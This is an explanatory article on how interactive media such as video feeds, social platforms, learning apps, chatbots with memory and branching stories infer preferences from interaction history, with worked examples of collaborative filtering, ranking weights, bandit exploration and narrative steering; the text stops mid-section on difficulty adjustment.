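# Personalising interactive media from interaction history: how preferences are inferred, how accurate the inferences are, and what over-adaptation costs

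## What does it mean for interactive media to adapt to one person?

Adaptive interactive media are programs and services that change what they offer a person based on what that person has already done in them. Short-video feeds, games, interactive stories, learning apps and AI assistants all do this to some degree, and they share a cycle of four steps. The software records what the person does, estimates from that record what the person likes, and uses the estimate to choose what to offer next. It then adds the person's response to the record, which it uses to make the next estimate.

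A person's interaction history is a record that can include views, pauses, skips, choices, searches, messages and replies to notifications. The software uses this history to estimate what the person likes, and each estimate is an inferred preference. The interest profile stores these estimates along with any interests the person has declared. Some profiles consist of readable labels such as "cooking" or "football", while others are long rows of numbers that people can't interpret.

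*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "personalisation" for systems that infer something about a specific individual, store it and keep updating it. A robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room is reacting to the room and would do the same for any listener. If the owner picks the voice from a menu, that is customisation, because the robot has inferred nothing. The paper adds that real systems often combine reactions to the surroundings, customisation and personalisation in a single interaction, and the same is true of screen-based media.

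### The cycle in four systems

The short-video feed is the purest example of media adapting to one person. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe one of China's largest, with more than 400 million users a day. The app shows one video at a time, filling the screen, and the user swipes up for the next. The platform computes a numerical summary of each user's tastes from their past behaviour. A recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger pool, then narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It scores these by how the user is likely to respond and sends the top 10 to 20 to the phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The other 280 also provide information about the user's tastes, because the user has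 at least glanced at each one before moving on.

In a branching story or game, the record consists of decisions. In a detective game, for example, the player might choose between questioning a witness, searching a flat and following a car. If one player questions everybody and skips every chase, the game could infer a liking for dialogue, put a new witness in the next chapter where another player would meet a chase, and note whether this player stops to talk to her. There is less evidence than in a feed, because an evening's play may contain only a few dozen choices that matter, all limited to options the writers provided. The evidence is also harder to interpret, since a player may choose a cruel answer because it suits the character, not because they like cruelty.

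A system can personalise some of its behaviour while keeping the rest generic. Duolingo, the language-learning app, sends learners a daily reminder to practise, which it used to pick at random from a pool of pre-written messages. In 2020 its engineers described a replacement that picks a message, checks whether the learner completes a lesson, and adjusts its later picks. Duolingo Research released data on some 200 million reminders, recording which message each one used and whether the learner responded within two hours. Much of the adjustment is to groups. One message worked very well on people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. The software also adapts to each learner by holding back messages they have seen recently, because a familiar message is less effective.

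A chatbot with memory goes through the same steps in words. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a person who once mentions liking Thai food; ChatGPT may take that into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. Whatever they type next, including any thanks or complaint, becomes part of the chat history that later answers can draw on. When the feature began in 2024, it depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember an upcoming trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has since taken over, which goes through many past conversations and writes and revises a summary of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the sources may include stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

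### Content preferences and interaction preferences

Content preferences are about the material's topics, genre and tone, while interaction preferences are about difficulty, pace, length, the amount of choice, and when and how often notifications arrive. Someone can love crime stories but hate making a decision every thirty seconds. A system that has learned only that they love crime stories will keep offering them stories that they abandon because of the constant decisions.

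People notice personalisation even in short text. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, a 2026 study of assistants that make unprompted suggestions, participants compared pairs of responses and chose the one that felt more appropriate, which was the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. The situations belonged to invented characters, so the participants' explanations matter more than that figure. Participants rejected even reasonable suggestions when they came too early, too late or during the wrong activity.

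Difficulty fits awkwardly in this group because it can be set from an estimate of ability rather than preference. IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, written by three of the people behind the app's difficulty system, explains that the system predicts whether a given learner will get a given exercise right, and that lessons draw on this prediction. The designers connect this estimate to preference by reasoning that people quit when material is too hard and learn little when it is too easy. Their controlled tests support them on average, since learners spent more time on exercises and moved on to harder material sooner with the system switched on. But some learners may just want an easy five minutes on the bus, and right and wrong answers alone would not reveal that.

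The two sorts of preference are also hard to tell apart in the record. About 20% of the lessons that people start on Duolingo go unfinished. The engineers suspected that many learners stopped when they hit something daunting, which would make quitting a sign that the lesson was too hard. But a learner might equally have found the topic dull, or had to get off the bus. In the first version of the system, the app reported answers only at the end of a lesson, so the system learned only from the lessons people finished.

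### What behaviour tells a system, and what people say

Implicit feedback is behaviour that software treats as evidence of preference. The standard example is watching a video to the end. Explicit feedback is a deliberate statement of preference, such as a rating, a survey answer or a tap on "Not Interested". *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts social networks where newcomers begin by choosing whom to follow with TikTok, which starts by drawing inferences from behaviour such as how long a person watches each video. TikTok also accepts explicit feedback, but the "Not Interested" button is in the share menu or behind a long press, and some users may never find it. A TikTok post (2023) advises anyone who wants a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

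Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. For example, the typical user of the Chinese platform spends roughly 1.8 hours a day in the app. Engagement is popular with the people who run such systems largely because it is easy to collect and to compare between two versions of a product. It does not measure whether users spent their time well.

Economists make a related distinction between revealed preferences, which are what a person's behaviour suggests they prefer, and stated preferences, which are what they say they prefer when asked. Suppose a woman says in a survey that she wants more science and less celebrity gossip, but then finishes every gossip video in her feed and swipes past the science. Her stated preference is for science and her revealed preference is for gossip. Her behaviour does not prove that she answered the survey out of vanity,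 since she may have given the survey more thought than she gave any of the swipes.

### Why systems personalise at all

The most obvious reason to personalise is that nobody can browse billions of videos, so something has to choose among them, and a single selection for everybody would suit most people badly. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which personalisation reduced the effort of searching and improved the match between people and items. The problem is milder for chatbots. A chatbot can answer almost any question in many ways, and a user who has already described their camera would rather not do so again before asking which flash will fit.

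Systems can ask people what they like instead of inferring it, and many do, but people have little patience for questionnaires. Andriella and colleagues point out that setting up a robot manually takes effort and training time, and puts people at a disadvantage if they lack the expertise, time or confidence to do it well. TikTok invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, and shows those who decline generally popular videos until it can start inferring their preferences from their first likes, comments and replays. Answers also go out of date, and few people return to a settings page to revise them.

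The Chinese video platform earns money from advertisements in the feed, commissions on the virtual gifts that viewers send to live-streamers, and commissions on goods sold through videos, all of which depend on people using the app. The platform's score for each video combines several predictions, such as how long the user will watch and whether they will share it, and the company weights each prediction according to its business goals. So the "best" video in the third step of the cycle is best by a standard that the company chose. Other companies choose different standards. In its reminder system, Duolingo counts a completed lesson as success, which is also a form of use but is closer to what the learner signed up for than another hour of scrolling.

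### Error and over-adaptation

Some failures of personalisation occur because the system's estimate of the person is wrong, and a better estimate fixes them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for a dinner recommendation while in Singapore, went home, and later wanted takeaway that was still open. An assistant with an outdated memory recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore. Errors also come from too little evidence. Andriella and colleagues note that a system with little information about a new user can fall back on stereotypes.

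Over-adaptation is fitting a system to inferred preferences so closely, or so often, that the person is worse off by their own considered judgement. This can happen even when the inferences are accurate. Suppose someone watches forty minutes of videos about break-ups after going through one, and a feed correctly infers an interest in the subject. If the feed then fills the next week with such videos, the person may well watch them, as predicted, although when calm they would say that they wanted the videos to stop. Better prediction would not fix this and could make it worse. TikTok acknowledges a related danger in its own feed, where optimising for relevance risks "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos".

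The words "considered judgement" matter because a person's immediate reaction can differ from what they think on reflection. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a formal model of a personal AI, which treats the user's immediate and reflective evaluations of an action as separate quantities. A feed mostly collects evidence of the immediate evaluation, so showing that a system has over-adapted requires evidence from outside the usage log. The simplest way to get that evidence is to ask the person.

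A field experiment on a Chinese video platform shows how hard it can be to classify a real case. In spring 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users until one had appeared in each user's feed. Luo and colleagues found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. They attribute this to the recommender system having previously shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign worked as exploration, which means showing items the system is uncertain about in order to learn, even if they suit the user less well at first. Users responded, and the system then showed them more celebrity content. This is a feedback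 loop, in which the system's recommendations shape the behaviour it next learns from.

Luo and colleagues treat the outcome as the correction of an error, since the estimates moved closer to what users really liked. A user who had meant to be asleep by one o'clock might call the same correction over-adaptation. The experiment measured hours of use but not regret, so we can't tell from its results which reading is right, and each may be right for different users. The explanation also assumes that users already had a taste for celebrities. If the videos created that taste, it would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that is caused by what the system showed them. A log of viewing times would look much the same in either case.

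## How does a system infer interests from what a person has done?

The software estimates how a person would respond to items they have never seen largely by comparing them with other people. If two viewers have watched many of the same programmes, a programme that only one of them has seen is a reasonable suggestion for the other. This approach, called collaborative filtering, needs only a record of who watched what, with no description of the programmes.

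Most of the early research relied on star ratings. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, used a log of channel changes instead, because they could not ask their television service's customers what they liked. Their method is dated, but it is simple enough to work through by hand and, like newer systems, it describes people and items with vectors (lists of numbers).

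### From a viewing record to a prediction

Picture a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each programme. Each cell holds a number r, which is how many times that viewer watched that programme. Partial viewings count as fractions, so 0.7 means that the viewer watched 70% of it. Hu and colleagues turn r into two separate numbers. The preference p is 1 if the viewer watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence c sets how much weight that 1 or 0 should carry:

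c = 1 + αr

The constant α controls how fast confidence grows with viewing, and a value of 40 worked well in their experiments. At that value, one full viewing gives a confidence of 41 and no viewing gives 1.

The model uses two numbers, p for preference and c for confidence, because the amount of viewing does not measure how much someone likes a programme. A person may watch their favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. Repeated viewing does make it less likely that the person watched the programme by accident, so it raises c but does not change p.

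Here is a small example, with three viewers and four programmes. The cells show r.

| | Baking contest | Food travel show | Football | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Ben has a preference of 1 for the baking contest, with confidence 41, and a preference of 0 for everything else, with confidence 1. The system must choose what to offer him next.

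The method gives each viewer a vector x and each programme a vector y. To predict a preference, it multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, which gives the inner product x·y. It looks for the vectors that make this total as small as possible:

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first part adds up the squared error for every pair of viewer and programme, multiplied by the confidence for that pair. The second part keeps the vectors small so that the model does not fit noise in the data, and λ sets its strength. The rest of the example leaves out the second part.

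Suppose that each vector has two entries, and that fitting has already placed both food programmes at (1, 0) and both sports programmes at (0, 1). The software groups the food programmes because Ana watched both, not because they were labelled as food. Let b be the first entry of Ben's vector. The baking contest adds 41(1 − b)² to the total and the food travel show adds (0 − b)². The sum is smallest when b is 41/42, or about 0.98. Ben's second entry is 0 because his recorded viewing is zero for both sports programmes. His predicted preference is therefore about 0.98 for the food travel show, which he has never watched, and 0 for football.

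Ben's not having watched the food travel show made almost no difference. This is appropriate, because he may not have known it existed, he may have been out, or another programme he liked may have been on at the same time. If the method had given his 1 and his 0 equal confidence, b would have been 0.5, a lukewarm prediction for both food programmes. The calculation still has to include the zeros, because without them every remaining preference would be 1, and the software could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everybody likes everything.

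In practice, each vector has between 20 and 200 entries. Nobody knows the programme vectors in advance, so the software starts with provisional ones and calculates the best vector for each viewer, as above. Then it holds the viewer vectors fixed and recalculates the programme vectors. It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle, which usually takes about ten rounds.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. They fitted it to four weeks of viewing, used it to rank all the programmes for each household, and checked where the following week's viewing fell in that ranking. They left out programmes the household had already watched, which are easy to predict. On average, a random ranking would put the watched programmes 50% of the way down the list, a simple popularity ranking put them 16.5% of the way down, and the full method put them 8.35%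 of the way down. With vectors of 100 entries, the method scored 8.56%, while a version that kept p but weighted every cell equally, instead of by confidence, scored 10.49%. A version that tried to predict r directly scored 13.4%.

They also point out a weakness in this kind of test. It measures how well a system predicts what people will watch anyway, but a recommender system is meant to find things they would otherwise have missed.

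### Reading the history in order

The table does not record when people watched things, so Ben's row would look the same whether he watched the baking contest last night or three weeks ago. For many purposes, the order matters a lot. Someone who has just finished the third episode of a series probably wants the fourth, and someone who watched six tent reviews in May may have bought a tent by June.

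A sequence model takes the history as an ordered list of events and predicts what the person will do next. To train it, engineers cut off real histories at some point, have the model predict the next action, and adjust the model according to how wrong it was. Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way, and many sequence models use the same design, the transformer. A transformer calculates how much weight to give each earlier event in a given prediction. Tent reviews in a person's history might count heavily when the model predicts whether that person will watch a video about campsites, and hardly at all for a football clip.

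The For You feed on the social network X selects posts in two stages, according to the description that X (2026) published with its code. In the first stage, one network turns the user's history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the software retrieves the posts whose vectors have the largest inner products with the user's. Hu and colleagues also used inner products, but X's networks calculate the vectors from much richer information. In the second stage, a transformer takes the history and the retrieved posts and estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or mute each one. A post's score does not depend on which other posts the software processes with it.

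X says that this change let it remove "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. These features are quantities that engineers define and calculate in advance, such as how often a user has liked a particular author's posts. X's description gives no figures on whether users' feeds improved, so it is evidence that the design works at scale, but not of how much it improves the feed.

Even a model that uses recent events may take time to reflect them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted analysis of X's August 2026 code, found that the system can store scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed within that time and enough posts remain, the software reuses the old scores instead of running the model again, so what the user did in the last two minutes may not affect the ranking.

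A conventional recommender retrieves candidate items and scores each one, whereas a generative recommender produces the identity of the next item directly. In a common version, engineers give every item a short code, and similar items share the first parts of their codes. The model then generates a code one part at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence word by word. The shared beginnings can help with new items, because a new pasta video gets a code that begins like those of other pasta videos. However, the model can generate a code that belongs to no item or to a deleted one, so the software has to check the result.

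Companies can use generative retrieval alongside older techniques. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a system at Meta that uses it as one of four ways to find videos that match a user's interests on Instagram. The others search by words, by similar vectors, and by videos that resemble ones the user has already responded to. In a randomised test with users who had just declared a new interest, switching off this dedicated retrieval layer lowered the share of new interests that received a matching video the same day by 13.7 percentage points. The test treated the layer as a whole, so it did not measure how much the generative part contributed.

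### Combining predictions into one score

A model like X's produces many predictions for each post. X's description from May 2026 lists 15 actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 predictions in the August code. To sort the posts, the software needs a single number for each, which it gets by multiplying every prediction by a weight and adding up the results:

score = Σ weight × probability of the action

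Twitter, now X, released a formula of this kind in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes it as the first published by any major platform. X released newer weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. Marking a post "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, muting its author −58.8 and reporting it −234.

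Changing a single weight can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the model estimates that a user has a 30% chance of liking a certain joke and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post meant to start an argument, the chances are 6% and 3%. The table covers only these two actions and keeps the weight of a like at 0.5.

| Weight of a reply | Joke | Argument | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.285 | 0.435 | Argument |
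| 5 | 0.200 | 0.180 | Joke |
| 5 for the joke, 20 for the argument | 0.200 | 0.630 | Argument |

All three rows use real weights. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about Twitter's earlier ranking model, gives 13.5 for a reply, and 5 is the basic weight from August 2026. In the last row, the user and the author of the argument follow each other, so X adds 15 to the reply weight if the post is not itself a reply or a repost.

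X introduced this bonus to reduce the ragebait, or posts designed to make people angry, that its reply prediction had promoted. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that this prediction had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait. People sent angry replies, and the system showed them more such posts. Bier described the remedy as a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reads the code as adding 15 to a base of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier also said the change had greatly reduced ragebait, although Engadget's writer had not noticed an improvement.

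The user's tastes and the model's estimates of them are the same in every row of the table. If she opened the app and found it full of arguments, she might conclude that it had inferred she enjoyed them, when in fact an engineer had changed a number in a settings file.

Each weight multiplies the estimated chance that this particular user will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports. After the August release, many people misread this and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Antipov explains that the chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so without a very large weight it would have no effect on the ranking. If the model put the chance of a report at one in a thousand for the argument above, the score would fall by 0.234. With a reply weight of 5, this would leave the argument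 at −0.054, and X's software would rank it below every post with a positive score.

### Interest profiles in plain language

Hu and colleagues could partly explain recommendations that come from unreadable vectors, because their method's prediction for a programme splits exactly into contributions from each programme the person had watched. When the system recommended *Spider-Man* to one viewer, the five largest contributions came from cartoons and adventure series, including *Batman* and *Superman*, and made up 40% of the prediction. This breakdown explains a single recommendation without producing a general description of the viewer, such as "likes superheroes".

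Researchers were building readable profiles long before they had capable language models. *Inferring User Interests in Microblogging Social Networks* (Piao and Breslin, 2017) reviews more than 50 studies, most of them about Twitter. The profiles were usually lists of keywords or of concepts that matched Wikipedia entries. If someone often mentioned Microsoft or followed its account, the software would add Microsoft to the list. Profiles built from posts fail for the many people who read but never post. Some researchers instead used the accounts that such people follow, but in two of the datasets, an average of only 10% and 12.7% of those accounts matched a Wikipedia entry.

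A language model can write a profile from views and likes alone. It is not limited to a fixed list of topics, so it could describe somebody's interest as "restoring old wooden boats". Meta's system first selects recent activity that covers a range of topics and groups related events. The language model then proposes interests.

A language model can write a plausible phrase that has no basis in the person's history. Meta's software therefore searches that history for events that match each phrase and discards the phrase if it finds fewer than three. It treats two phrases as duplicates if they rest on the same events, even when the wording is quite different. This check can establish that a person watched videos about boats, but only that person can confirm that they care about boats.

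Phrases have some practical advantages over vectors. A person can read them and object to them. The software can use a phrase as a search query, so it can find a suitable video even if few people have watched it yet. People can also add phrases for interests that don't yet show in their history. If someone types "painting" into their profile, the system can look for painting videos straight away, whereas a system that learns only from behaviour would have to wait for the person to come across some.

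A phrase, however, leaves out a lot. Two people may both have "cooking" in their profiles, but one may want quick, funny videos and the other slow, exact ones. A vector can capture that difference without anyone having to name it. Meta uses the phrases alongside its existing ranking models, so the list of interests users see is only part of what the system has inferred. Cost is another limitation. Guo and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model, would cost about 216 times as much to run for this task as a small model with three billion parameters. Meta trained a small model to write the profiles, and it updates each profile with new activity instead of reprocessing the whole history.

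### Gaps and distortions in the record

All of these methods depend on the interaction history, which is incomplete in predictable ways.

If a new viewer has watched nothing, every p in their row is 0. The vector that minimises the error is then all zeros, so every programme scores 0 and the software has no basis for ranking them. Researchers call this the cold start problem. Until the person has some history, systems usually rely on other information, such as general popularity, answers to a few questions at sign-up (as on TikTok), or the accounts the person chooses to follow. X's code includes an optional rule, off by default, that multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a new user doesn't follow by 0.00001. When the rule is on, the user's feed comes almost entirely from accounts they follow.

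A system may need only a little history to infer a person's interests. When Hu and colleagues grouped households by how much television they watched, predictions were clearly worse only for the group that watched almost none.

New items have the same problem, because nobody has responded to them yet. A system can estimate their appeal from their text, sound or pictures, or it can show them to some users to start with. X takes the second approach and can raise one post to around 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views.

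**Shared accounts.** Hu and colleagues were surprised that predictions did not keep improving for households that watched more, since more data usually helps when people give ratings. They suspected that the heaviest viewing came from televisions that several people shared. If Ben and Cleo from the example shared a television, its vector would be about (0.98, 1), and the system would recommend food and sport to whoever was watching.

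The standard solution for shared accounts is to give each person a separate profile, which works only if people remember to switch. Otherwise the software can divide the history by session or by time of day. Hu and colleagues suggested adding the time of viewing to their model because people watch different kinds of programme at different hours. Sequence models have some advantage in telling viewers apart, since three cartoons in a row are a good sign that a child is watching. But one adult who likes thrillers on weekdays and cartoons on Sunday mornings can leave much the same record as a family.

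People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so items at the top get more clicks whatever their quality. Suppose 80% of visitors look at the first item and 8% click on it, while 20% look at the tenth and 4% click on it. The first item gets twice as many clicks, but the tenth is more attractive, because 20% of the people who looked at it clicked, compared with 10% for the first. To correct for this, engineers divide each click by the chance that the person looked at that position. They can estimate these chances by swapping items at random on a small share of visits, since any change in an item's clicks must then come from its position. Another common method is to give the model the position as an input during training, then enter the same position for every item when ranking new ones.

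Television viewing records can overstate interest, because a set left on all night keeps logging programmes when nobody is watching. Hu and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to each successive programme after a change of channel, so that the third counted for half and the fifth for almost nothing. A video app that plays the next item automatically needs a similar correction.

**Learning only from what was shown.** A person can respond only to what the system has offered. An item they never saw and one they saw and skipped are very different evidence, but both would be zeros in the viewing table. Hu and colleagues gave all their zeros the same confidence to save computation, and suggested that a more careful version would consider whether the programme had been available to the viewer. A feed can distinguish these cases better than television can, because it has a record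 of everything it put on the screen. Similarly, according to Antipov, X counts negative reactions towards its ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed, which makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing the link and reporting it together.

Even a complete record of what people saw is a biased sample, because the system chose whom to show each item to. For example, suppose a service has 1,000 food lovers and 1,000 other users, and shows a new cookery video to 90% of the food lovers and 10% of the others. If half of the food lovers and a fifth of the others would finish the video when shown it, the log will contain 1,000 showings and 470 finishes. That is a finish rate of 47%, but the rate would be 35% if the service showed the video to everyone.

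The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each finish by the chance that the service would show the video to that person. The 450 finishes by food lovers become 500 and the 20 by other users become 200, for a total of 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. This estimate is less stable because each of those 20 people now counts as ten, so a few unusual ones could skew it. If the service had shown the video only to food lovers, it would have had no finishes by other users to reweight, and would have had to show the video to some of them to learn whether they liked it.

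## How does the system change the options it offers in feeds, stories and games?

A system that always offers the item with the highest predicted appeal is exploiting what it has learned about a person. A system that explores also offers some items with lower predicted appeal, to look for interests that the person's history does not yet show. People have limited time and patience, which limits how much a system can explore.

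### Why a best guess can stay wrong

Suppose a feed can offer a new user two kinds of clip, comedy and woodworking. Over the long run she would finish 40% of the comedy clips and 60% of the woodworking clips, but the software has no data on her yet. It shows her one of each. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that she finishes the comedy clip and skips the woodworking clip. If she does, the software estimates her finish rate at 100% for comedy and 0% for woodworking.

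If the software always shows the kind of clip with the higher estimate, the viewer will never see another woodworking clip. Each comedy clip she skips lowers the comedy estimate, which settles near 40% but can't reach 0 because she finished the first one. The woodworking estimate stays at 0 because the software collects no more evidence about her interest in woodworking. Out of 1,000 clips she finishes about 400, when she could have finished 600 with woodworking clips. This problem isn't visible in the log, because the software predicts her response to comedy quite accurately.

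A bandit algorithm is a rule for choosing repeatedly between options when each choice reveals only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines has the same problem. The simplest version picks at random some of the time, say 10%, and otherwise picks the option that looks best so far. In the example, about one clip in 20 would then be about woodworking. If she finishes the next woodworking clip, the estimate for woodworking jumps to 50%, probably above comedy's by that point, and the software switches. If she skips it, the software will show her another later. Once the estimates have settled, she finishes about 59% of what she sees, one percentage point less than if the software always showed her the better option.

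Random exploration wastes some showings on options that the software already understands well. Another common rule gives each option a bonus for uncertainty:

score = finish rate + √(2 ln n / k)

Here n is the number of clips shown so far, k is how many of them were of the kind being scored, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the user has finished one of three comedy clips and skipped the only woodworking clip. Comedy scores 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29 and woodworking scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the system shows another woodworking clip. The second number in each sum is the bonus, which shrinks as more clips of that kind are shown.

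Duolingo uses a bandit algorithm to choose between reminder messages. Such an algorithm can only find options that score well on the chosen measure. For example, if the measure is how many clips people finish, it will favour clips that people finish, whether or not they are glad to have watched them.

### How a story manager picks the next event

A poor clip in a feed wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time, and the next clip doesn't depend on it. An event in an interactive story limits what can sensibly follow it, so the story manager, the software that decides what happens next, has to plan whole sequences of events. Researchers usually call this software a drama manager. Many story managers follow the designer's idea of a good story and treat all players alike.

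*Interactive Storytelling* (Thue, Bulitko and colleagues, 2007) describes PaSSAGE, a storytelling system that adapts to the player. It keeps a player model, which is a running estimate of how the person likes to play. The model has five weights, for fighting, gaining riches, thinking creatively, following a complex plot and taking dramatic action. The designers decide in advance how each possible player action changes the weights. In one example, asking for a reward in exchange for help raises the weight for riches from 41 to 141.

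Writers label each course of action in an event with the styles of play it suits. PaSSAGE compares these labels with the player's weights, using the same inner product that matched viewers to television programmes, and selects the event with the best-matching course of action. It compares only events from the same stage of the plot, such as the hero's call to adventure, so the story keeps its structure.

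In a playthrough that Thue and colleagues describe, the player's early comments suggested an interest in riches, among other things, so PaSSAGE had a friend tell her character about bounties for potion ingredients. The player was not interested, and PaSSAGE lowered her weight for riches from 101 to 61. It could not replace the event at that point, so it had the friend try a second motive, the mystery of one rare ingredient.

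To test PaSSAGE, the team had 90 university students play a short game inspired by "Little Red Riding Hood". Half played the adaptive version, and the rest played one of two fixed versions. Across all players, the statistical confidence was 74% that the adaptive version was more fun and 71% that it gave players a stronger sense of influence. Researchers usually look for at least 95%. The best result was 93% for fun, among the 59 women who found the game easy to follow. But the team examined several subgroups, which made it more likely that one would look good by chance. PaSSAGE also had little room to adapt in this test, because it had only two events to choose between at each of three decision points.

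Yu and Riedl (2012), in *A Sequential Recommendation Approach for Interactive Personalized Story Generation*, objected that there was no clear evidence that such player types predict which plots people enjoy. They used collaborative filtering instead, and applied it to story prefixes. A prefix is the story so far. Imagine a small branching story with three complete versions, where the numbers stand for plot points:

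| Complete story | Predicted rating for one reader |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2, 6, 5 | 3.8 |

Two of these stories end at plot point 5, but they count as different prefixes because they reach it by different routes. After each plot point, readers rate the story so far from 1 to 5. The software puts all readers' ratings in a table, with prefixes in place of television programmes, and predicts the missing ratings from readers with similar patterns. This reader has just finished plot point 2. The second complete story has the highest predicted rating, so the software shows plot point 3. It then collects another rating and repeats the calculation.

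Yu and Riedl drew 154 possible stories, each about 1,000 words long, from four *Choose Your Own Adventure* books. In the training phase, 31 people each rated ten random stories. Then 21 new readers and 11 from the first group each read five random stories, ten personalised ones and five more random ones. The first five were a form of exploration, since the software needed those ratings before it could personalise anything. On average, readers rated the random stories 2.94 and the personalised ones 3.89. Among the new readers alone, the averages were 2.90 and 3.81.

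In a follow-up experiment in *Personalized Interactive Narratives via Sequential Recommendation of Plot Points*, Yu and Riedl had people rate each plot point separately instead of rating the story so far. Personalised stories then did no better than random ones, which showed that the order of events was essential.

This is much stronger evidence than the PaSSAGE study's, but it concerns reading more than playing, because the software picked every branch in these tests. The method also depends on people stopping to rate the story, which *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* (2022) calls its main disadvantage. Yu and Riedl accept that frequent ratings may disrupt immersion, but say the ratings can stop after a short training phase. Asking players to describe their own style in a questionnaire may not be a good substitute. Rivera-Villicana, Zambetta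 and colleagues (2018) tried this with a text adventure in *Informing a BDI Player Model for an Interactive Narrative* and found that players' self-assessments did not give accurate profiles.

### Steering players through the options they see

Players who choose for themselves may not pick the branch that the software predicts they will enjoy most. To address this, Yu and Riedl wrote several options that lead to the same plot point and used software to select which ones each player sees.

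They first tried this on a single scene, in which an official advises the player to give up a search for the Yeti and photograph tigers instead. Three options continued the search, for reasons such as fame or concern for a missing friend. Four led to the tigers, for reasons such as money or safety. The software used ratings from 39 earlier players to predict which reasons would appeal to each new player. To steer a player towards one branch, it showed the two options for that branch that it predicted would appeal most, and the one option for the other branch that it predicted would appeal least. Without steering, 27.8% of players chose the tigers. Among the 27 people in the test, this rose to 66% when tigers were the target and fell to 5% when the Yeti was.

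In that experiment the researchers set the target themselves. *Optimizing Players' Expected Enjoyment in Interactive Stories* (Yu and Riedl, 2015) combined steering with predictions of what each player would enjoy. Aiming for the story with the highest predicted rating worked badly, because a player might make a different choice at the last branch and end up in a story they disliked. The paper's rule instead multiplies each story's predicted rating by the chance that the player will reach it. For example, a story with a predicted rating of 5 and a 40% chance scores 2.0, while a story with a rating of 4 and an 80% chance scores 3.2, so the software aims for the second.

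Yu and Riedl trained the system on 80 people and tested it on another 101, who each read five stories without steering and then a sixth with it.

| Rule for choosing the target | Players | Average rating without steering | Average rating with steering | Target branch chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted rating | 28 | 3.41 | 3.50 | 65.7% |
| Branch with the best average rating | 26 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 64.6% |
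| Rating multiplied by chance of reaching it | 47 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 81.3% |

The third group's rise of 0.82 probably overstates the new rule's effect, since this group happened to start lowest. In a fairer comparison, between the steered stories only, the new rule beat the first by 0.46 points, a statistically significant difference, but its lead over the second could be due to chance. Some of the steering came from showing two options for the target branch and one for each alternative. When 50 more players saw one option per branch, they took the target branch 70.8% of the time, and their ratings still rose from 3.28 to 3.74.

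Yu and Riedl argue that this preserves the player's freedom, because every branch always has at least one option leading to it. They also describe the aim as giving players "the appearance of full agency", and they did not ask players in the Yeti experiment how free they felt. Every author of a branching story limits the options, but a printed book offers all its readers the same ones. This software predicts which reasons will persuade a particular player and withholds the best reasons for choosing another branch, and the player cannot tell. The stakes are low in an adventure story, and the ratings suggest that players benefited, but critics of personalisation see the same technique as a threat to autonomy when a company uses it to serve its own interests.

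### Adjusting difficulty and choosing opponents

Dynamic difficulty adjustment changes how hard a game is during play, usually to match the challenge to the player's skill. Thue and colleagues give the example of *SiN Episodes: Emergence*, a shooting game in which the chance that a fallen enemy drops a health pack depends partly on the player's accuracy and number of kills.

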